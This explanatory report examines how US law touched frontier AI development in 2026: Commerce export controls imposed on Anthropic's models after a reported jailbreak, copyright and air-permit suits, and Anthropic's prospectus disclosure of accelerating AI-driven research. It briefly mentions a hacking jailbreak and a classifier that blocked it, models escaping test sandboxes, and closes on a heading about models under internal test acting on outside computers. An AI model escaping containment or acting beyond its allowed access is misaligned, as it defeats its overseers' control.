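On 26 June, Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give it to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained fully restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

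That same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. It had planned to offer the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI attributed the limited preview to a request rather than a legal order. Officials approved the partners one by one, according to the Yicai article *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). About two weeks later, the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

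Commerce withdrew all controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

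The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

As a result of the dispute over two released models, Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. The promise is only to provide access before "broad release", so Anthropic could keep it and still let staff use a new model for months before any official tried it.

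### The legal basis

Commerce controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, and a company checks whether its product is on the list and whether the destination requires a licence. BIS can instead use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment.

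Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It has often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it named no buyer and applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

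The second ground, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 act. It lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and lists a notice to an individual company as an example of such a control. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

The military-intelligence rule fits the government's stated fear fairly well. A model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws would interest a foreign intelligence service, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports a finding of risk. But the rule concerns a short list of countries, while the letter also covered people in countries such as Canada who used Fable 5 for everyday tasks. Commerce could answer that a spy can open an account from anywhere, so a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown nevertheless says a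 worldwide requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

The interim-control power extends beyond those countries, but the act sets out a process for identifying emerging technologies before Commerce controls them. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process they understood the act to require. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard.

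### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if Commerce could control the models, it had to show that Anthropic was exporting them. Sending the weights to a computer in Germany would be an export. When a customer in Germany asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer goes to Germany. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) writes that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

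The government relied on the deemed-export rule in 15 C.F.R. 734.13 for foreign nationals inside the United States. Under that rule, a "release" of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, but under export law a release happens only when a foreign person learns the controlled technology itself. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using the model does not meet this test. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Users of Fable 5 see neither its weights nor its source code.

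BIS had also published three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on software that customers use over the internet. It said such use was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Cloud companies had relied on these opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

The government's best argument is that people can copy a model through its answers, which is called distillation. A rival laboratory sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The rival never obtains the weights, but its model may gain many of the original's abilities. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models this way. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can reveal the technology, then access to the model amounts to a release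 of it.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy from older software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to something like the source, though the process is difficult and inefficient. Yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model a release.

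This reply works well for ordinary users, who copy nothing when they ask for help with a tax form. It is weaker for a laboratory that sends millions of questions to train a competing model, because that laboratory's access is no longer merely potential. But that would justify a control on the laboratory or on bulk querying, not on every foreign national. The report that prompted the letter also had little to do with distillation. It was about whether users could get help with hacking.

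Rozenshtein also raises the theory that a model's answer could be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items, which might cover an answer containing working attack code, and the user plainly receives that answer. Rozenshtein objects that the letter named two whole models, not a type of answer, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help anyone build. He also thinks that, under this theory, a blanket ban would require proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

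In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that current law does not cover such use. The bill is some evidence for this reading, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about what existing law covers, and a vote by one chamber does not settle what a statute passed in 2018 means.

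Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars controls on "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review essay, that act is an even weaker legal basis than the export regulations, partly because Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify as such materials.

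### Foreign nationals on the developer's staff

The government has a better case when the foreign national works for the developer, because some employees handle the model itself, while customers only receive its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay, despite its doubts about customer access, says access to weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein also calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls.

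Under this reading of the deemed-export rule, a developer exports an unreleased model's weights to India if an Indian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa copies them from one of the company's machines to another. This counts as an export even though the company has sold nothing and the weights have not left the building. The company would need a licence if Commerce had imposed a licence requirement on the model.

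A developer could still contest this because weights, like object code, are numbers that a computer runs and that nobody can read as instructions. If a court classed weights as software in object code form, the exclusion for object code would protect employees' access as well.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule treated the weights of some advanced models as technology. It created an entry for them, 4E091, in which the E stands for technology. But the government never enforced the rule.

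Most employees who use an internal model do not need its weights, because they send it requests through an interface, as customers do. A licence requirement for their use would therefore raise the same dispute about prompts. But some staff work with the training code, and the deemed-export rule expressly covers source code. Commerce could therefore restrict foreign researchers' access to the code used to build a model more easily than it could stop them from asking the finished model questions.

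Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the security problem. In the longer term, it would make it harder for American developers to hire the foreign specialists they depend on. On 26 June, the second letter partly addressed these concerns by letting Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, four days before the government lifted the controls generally.

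### A model that stays in-house

Neither provision that Lutnick cited depends on a sale or a public launch, so export law can apply before a model is released. Commerce could have sent a similar letter when Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February, and required a licence before any foreign employee received the weights. It would have needed to find a risk that the model would reach foreign military intelligence, or to treat the model as an emerging technology.

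Officials would have to know that the model existed before they could use this power. In June, the warning came from Amazon, whose researchers had tested Fable 5 after its launch. The 2018 act lets Commerce demand records from companies subject to it, but does not require a developer to announce that it has finished training a model.

Nationality limits the power further. If 100 people at a company can obtain the weights of a new model and 30 of them are foreign nationals, a letter from Commerce would require the company to remove those 30 from the work or get licences for them. The other 70 could continue to train the model and use it for research. If all 100 were US persons (such as citizens or permanent residents), the letter would change nothing, because the company would not be exporting anything.

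Lutnick's letter also covered any "transfer (in-country)", which the regulations define as a change of user or use within a single foreign country. That provision does not help Commerce control a model that stays in the United States, even if one American hands it to another.

This limit makes sense for a law meant to keep technology away from foreign powers, but it is poorly suited to other dangers that people associate with internal use. A model that escapes from a sandbox can do the same damage whether an American or a Canadian started the test, and a rogue employee may be a US citizen. Even against espionage, a licence requirement can keep the weights from foreign employees who follow the rules, but it won't stop someone who is willing to steal them.

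A letter about internal use would also be less disruptive than the one in June. Anthropic shut out American customers because it could not tell them apart from foreign ones. A company knows far more about its employees than about its customers, so it could bar only those the letter covered. Losing its foreign researchers might still lead a developer to negotiate, as losing two products did in June. The government might then obtain a promise to delay or test a model, even though export law gave it no power to demand one.

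### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics objected to both how Commerce made its decision and how much power it claimed. Commerce held no hearing, and Anthropic learned of the restriction from a letter that took effect immediately. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. If Sacks is right that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, the company had some warning, but it still had no chance to contest the evidence before an independent decision-maker.

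Commerce did not formally consult other departments either. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so a company that asks permission to export can get a wider review than one that Commerce orders to stop.

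Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, and said it rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the reason for the worldwide restriction is harder to understand.

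Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion somewhat, since Anthropic was no longer the only company whose launch the government had limited. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic's model had already launched when the company received an order.

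The broadest objection is that the administration created a licensing system without a statute. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to such a system, though no single step created it. Less than two weeks after the president disclaimed any mandatory licensing, Commerce had taken two models away from the public. OpenAI then accepted a limited launch and waited for approval to expand it.

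The letter did not legally contradict the June order. Section 3(c) provides only that the order's section on the framework does not authorise licensing, and Commerce relied on a different law. In practice, however, the letter and the order worked together. When a House member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary programme, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he used the language of licensing, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

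The unpublished August framework did little to address the charge. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished. The next day, officials showed it to representatives of more than ten companies. According to 高, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments led the design of the classified tests that decide which models the framework covers. The threshold depends on a model's ability to attack and defend computer networks, but the exact standard is secret.

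The framework leaves out open-weight models, and officials told the companies that they would not seek voluntary tests of such models for now. This is an odd gap if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign intelligence services, because anyone, including those services, can download the weights. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards for evaluating models and its basis for the export controls on Anthropic.

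"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on developers that summer but overstates the law. A true licensing system requires a developer to get permission before it acts. No statute required OpenAI to wait for clearance, and if the company had refused, Commerce would probably have had to rely on the same untested reading of export law. The charge also concerns release, and nothing the government did in June stopped an American employee of either company from training a new model or using one internally.

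Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted the arrangement to become permanent. OpenAI said this kind of process should not be "the long-term default", and both companies pressed the administration for a codified procedure, Axios reported. Anthropic had accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted that power set out in a statute with a fair and transparent process.

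Some critics think the executive may need such a power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It suggests that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Just Security points out that Commerce may have had no alternative to a private, one-off order while the government was unwilling to consider broader AI safety rules.

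An emergency power is most justified when a delay of weeks would let many people misuse a dangerous model. Writing a public rule can take months, while an is-informed letter takes effect the day it arrives. Fable 5 was a poor test of the case for such a power because Anthropic reported that weaker public models could do what had alarmed the government. Acting that fast would be valuable against a uniquely dangerous model, but officials would still need a way to correct a mistake quickly. Resolving the June dispute took eighteen days of private negotiation.

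### The lawsuit and the November rule

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 to build and run its legal software, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The suit might have led to a ruling on whether Commerce had the power it claimed. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The company had employees in Canada, so it had a direct interest in foreign access.

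Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The argument was sensible because the act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging agency action. One of the few remaining ways to challenge such a decision is to claim that officials acted wholly outside their powers.

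Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, a lawyer at Spencer Fane, which had represented Legion, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

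BIS addressed remote access again in November, in a rule about chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The control therefore applies to the export or transfer of a physical product. BIS did not state in the rule that a foreigner who sends a prompt to an American model has received an export.

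The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091 for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That was the only entry on the control list written for weights. To keep an unreleased model's weights from a developer's foreign staff, Commerce would now probably have to send another letter or write a new rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the list. A public entry there could set one technical standard for all developers. But like the letter, it would restrict only exports, so US persons could continue to use the model inside the company.

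## Copyright suits, air permits and securities filings

Export law can apply to a model in development only when a foreign person may receive something. Three other kinds of federal law can apply just as early, regardless of the staff's nationality: copyright law when a developer copies books, air-pollution law when it burns gas to power its chips, and securities law when it sells shares. Congress wrote these laws to protect authors, nearby residents and investors, but lawsuits and filings under them have also revealed facts about AI development that no federal AI statute required anyone to disclose.

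### Copying books for training

A developer copies text long before it has a model to release. It downloads books, articles and web pages, stores and cleans them, and uses them in pretraining. The Copyright Act of 1976 gives copyright owners the exclusive right to make copies, so any of these steps can infringe even if no customer sees the result. The developer's main defence is fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, a court considers its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

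In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued in August 2024 over the copying of books. Anthropic had started downloading pirated books in early 2021, about two years before it released its first Claude model, and eventually held more than seven million pirated copies. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on these acts separately in June 2025. He held that training on the authors' books was fair use, because the model learned from them to produce different text. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. He also accepted that Anthropic could scan books it had purchased, since each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, even if it might later use some of them for training.

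The judge then allowed a class action over the pirated library. A court can usually award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The class came to cover about 482,000 works, so the possible award ranged widely:

482,000 × $750 ≈ $360 million

482,000 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to a settlement that required it to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files, but not any models. The settlement covered only past conduct and did not release claims over Claude's output.

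Other judges have reasoned differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he wrote that training would often be unlawful if authors could prove that a model's output would flood the market for their books. Earlier that year, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair-use defence from a company that copied a rival's legal summaries to train a search tool, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. An appeals court heard that case in December 2025. Rulings by trial judges do not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether training on copyrighted work is fair use.

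### What a copyright suit can uncover and stop

Once a suit survives its early stages, each side can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and inspect data through a process called discovery. The material must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Discovery in *Kadrey* produced staff messages in which a Meta engineer said that downloading pirated files on a company laptop did not feel right. In the *New York Times*' suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts examined training data on secured computers, and a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed.

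Discovery can therefore go deeper into a developer's records than most of the agency powers described so far. A copyright owner could ask what an unreleased model was trained on and how often it repeated passages word for word. Tests of how well it wrote novels might also be relevant, because they bear on the market for human authors' books, but tests of whether it could help someone make a pathogen almost certainly would not be, because they don't bear on whether the copying was fair.

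Judges also usually order that confidential material be shared only with the lawyers and experts in the case. A lawyer who found an alarming test result in staff messages generally could not give it to a newspaper or a government testing body without permission.

A court can order a developer to stop infringing, and to destroy infringing copies and the articles used to make them. The *New York Times* asked for the destruction of models trained on its work. To get such an order, it would probably have to show that the weights contain copies of its articles, which is easier to argue if the model can reproduce long passages. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff who wants an injunction must also show that money would not be an adequate remedy. Music publishers failed to meet this requirement in March 2025, when a judge refused to bar Anthropic from training future models on their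 lyrics because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm.

As with the FTC's deletion orders, the remedy depends on how the developer obtained or used the data, regardless of what the model can do. Bullock and colleagues judged that copyright law was unlikely to provide direct oversight of frontier models but could facilitate it. For example, Congress could protect developers from copyright suits if they accepted inspections of their models. The threat of a $72 billion award would make that offer attractive to developers.

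### Gas turbines near Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, has large data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. To get electricity quickly, it brought in gas turbines, many of them on trailers. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Under the Clean Air Act, a company generally needs a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution, so the requirement can apply before training starts, and even before the chips arrive.

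State and local authorities issue most of these permits under plans approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The county health department treated the turbines at xAI's first Memphis site as temporary and exempt from permitting for up to 364 days. Environmental groups counted as many as 35 turbines there in the spring of 2025. That July, the county granted a permit for 15.

xAI then installed turbines a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a larger project called Colossus 2. It began with 18 in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The civil-rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued on 14 April 2026. As Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, reports, they allege that xAI and a subsidiary built and ran 27 turbines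 there without the required permits or the best available pollution controls. The site allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

xAI's main defence was that its turbines are "mobile" and so need no permit. Permit rules for power plants and factories do not cover vehicles or certain portable engines, such as a generator that a builder moves from site to site. The exemption makes sense for a machine that soon leaves, but dozens of turbines that power one data centre work much like a fixed power station, with or without wheels. The EPA's own turbine standards, which it revised in January 2026, do not exempt a turbine merely because it is portable.

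The EPA had not brought its own case against xAI. In June, the Justice Department intervened in the NAACP's case on national-security grounds to try to end it. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security and disclosed that the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war.

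On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later, the government filed a complaint asking her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection. The government mainly argues that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over the enforcement of federal law, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). It has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, with xAI's support.

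Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss on 30 October. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan and that private citizens may sue to enforce the Act, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The suit can now proceed, but she has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The plaintiffs want her to stop the turbines until xAI has permits. The Act also allows penalties of more than $120,000 a day for each violation.

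### What a turbine says about a model

Power records can help outsiders estimate how much computing a site can do. Suppose a developer's permit application lists turbines that supply 500 megawatts, and each AI chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking:

500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 333,000 chips

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the site performs about 1.3 × 10^20 operations per second. It could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just under nine days. The Commerce Department wanted similar information about large computing clusters under its 2024 reporting rule.

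The estimate is rough because newer chips do more work per kilowatt. It also does not show whether the site is training a model or answering customers' questions. The turbine data would not show whether a model could attack a computer network or had escaped from a test environment.

In the Southaven emissions suit, the government disclosed that Grok had been used in combat to argue that the suit should stop. The disclosure concerned a model that a customer was already using, and officials made it because they thought it would help their case. They would have had less reason to volunteer evidence that a model was dangerous to the public.

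An order to stop the turbines could slow training, perhaps considerably if xAI had no other source of power. But it would affect harmless and dangerous models equally, and training could resume once the company obtained permits or a grid connection. A model's military usefulness may even protect its developer from such an order, since the government cited the armed forces' reliance on Grok as a reason to keep the data centre running.

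### A safety threshold in a prospectus

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to investors. Anthropic filed its registration statement on Form S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times before its shares began trading on 19 November.

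One of the risks concerned the use of AI to speed up the company's own research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold requires the pace of model improvement to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. AI's contribution to research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling.

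Anthropic changed its description of this risk within two weeks. In October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. It also said that, based on its estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

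On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the system card covered only that model, while Anthropic was telling investors where its research is heading.

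Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed it. The filing did not include the names of the future models or the size or timing of the expected acceleration.

Meeting the threshold gave no government agency new power over Anthropic. Under its own policy, the company plans to record critical development work more fully, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and test the alignment of its models more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

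### METR's evidence on acceleration

METR's November assessment, which Anthropic partly redacted, is the best outside account of the research behind this determination. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

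METR relied publicly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. It found that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Different choices in the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

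Anthropic's threshold requires the pace to double and AI to be plausibly responsible for much of the increase. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to open-ended work.

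In August, Anthropic had been more cautious, writing in its public risk report that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

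The public statement was literally true, but it left out how narrow the margin was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's earlier review, in May (2026), was harsher. It found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about research risks, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

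The redactions make the November determination hard to check. The withheld material included forecasts of how future models would perform, which matter a great deal when a company says it has met a threshold because of what it expects. METR found some of the redactions difficult to describe without revealing what they withheld.

### What investors have a right to know

Securities law required Anthropic to avoid misleading statements and to disclose material information that the SEC's rules call for, but not to publish everything it knew. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh the probability against the magnitude, following *Basic v. Levinson* (1988).

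If a developer sees a 2 percent chance of an accident with an internal model that would cost the company $50 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion, which could matter to investors even though the accident is unlikely. Courts do not apply the test as a formula. Its main weakness for public safety is that it measures importance to investors. If the same accident would cost strangers another $500 billion that the company would never have to pay, that harm would have little bearing on the value of its shares.

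SEC rules require a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky. Lawyers have good reason to list as many as they can, so readers can't easily tell which dangers the company takes seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the October filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

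A warning can also be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. A federal appeals court applied this principle to Alphabet in 2021 and to Facebook in 2023. The principle may explain why Anthropic replaced its warning that it might miss an acceleration with an admission that it had missed one, although the company has not given its reasons.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). If the price fell to $63 because a false statement came to light, the company could owe investors $20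 a share and face claims of nearly $20 billion in total. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

Forecasts normally receive more protection under a safe harbour that Congress created in 1995 for companies' predictions made with proper warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a statement of opinion can also mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. Anthropic disclosed that it had relied on expectations and was still assessing the data, which would help it defend the determination. An investor could still argue that the missing forecasts made the statement misleading, but would have to show that those forecasts differed from what the prospectus implied.

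The SEC does not check whether a developer's claims about AI are right. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. SEC staff can ask questions about a filing, and the agency can suspend a misleading registration statement, which would stop the sale of shares but not the research.

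Companies that stay private disclose far less. Under exemptions for private offerings, they can sell shares to institutions and wealthy people with little more than a short notice to the SEC. They cannot legally defraud those investors, but the investors usually promise to keep what they learn confidential. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by its October filing. It had therefore financed several generations of models without publishing a prospectus.

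Listed companies must file annual and quarterly reports, but they do not have to announce every important fact immediately. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence violates the SEC's main antifraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. Listed companies must also report a cybersecurity incident, which could include the theft of model weights, within four business days of deciding that it is material. But an incident involving one internal model may be too small to matter to a very large company's shareholders. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June.

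### Indirect oversight

The argument for relying on such laws is that they already exist and that people outside the government can enforce them. Authors, neighbours and shareholders can sue even when an agency lacks the staff or political will to enforce the law. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from one of the organisations representing the NAACP, describes citizen suits as a backstop for when regulators fail to act. The Southaven suit supports that view, because it has so far survived the federal government's attempts to end it.

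The threat of a suit can also change what a company is willing to say. In August, Anthropic told the public that it was below a factor of two, and by November it was telling investors that it had met the threshold. Liability for the prospectus probably encouraged that candour, but it was not the only reason. Anthropic had newer data by then, METR had published its own findings five days earlier, and the company had already planned to say more about acceleration.

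The objection is that none of these laws gives any agency authority over what a model can do. A developer could license every book it used, buy electricity from the grid and raise money privately. It could then train a model with severe cyber capabilities and use it internally for a year without the danger being revealed under any of the three laws. Another developer could face claims under all three over a model that only predicts the weather, if it had copied maps without permission, run turbines without a permit and misled its shareholders.

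Using copyright, air-quality and securities law as a substitute for AI safety law would also allow unfair enforcement. Officials who disliked a developer could search its permits and contracts for a violation while ignoring a favoured competitor with a more dangerous model. People who want the law to govern only the use of AI would have good reason to object. So would people who want it to cover development, because a company under this pressure would spend its money on cleaner turbines and book licences rather than on better safety tests.

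Securities disclosure comes closest to useful oversight because it can cover internal research directly, as Anthropic's filing did. But what a company discloses depends on what matters to investors, who may welcome the same acceleration that worries safety researchers. Copyright and air-pollution cases are mainly useful as occasional sources of evidence about training data and computing capacity.

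Congress can get information more directly, by subpoena. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see METR's full report. A congressional committee can demand documents for a legitimate legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to regulate AI research, without waiting for a developer to infringe a copyright, build a power plant or sell shares. It could ask for the redacted forecasts and, if the company agreed or the committee insisted, review them in private to limit the risk of helping competitors. But a committee that found the forecasts alarming could not order Anthropic to slow down, because Congress would have to pass a law to do that.

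## When a model under internal test acts on outside computers: the 2026 incidents

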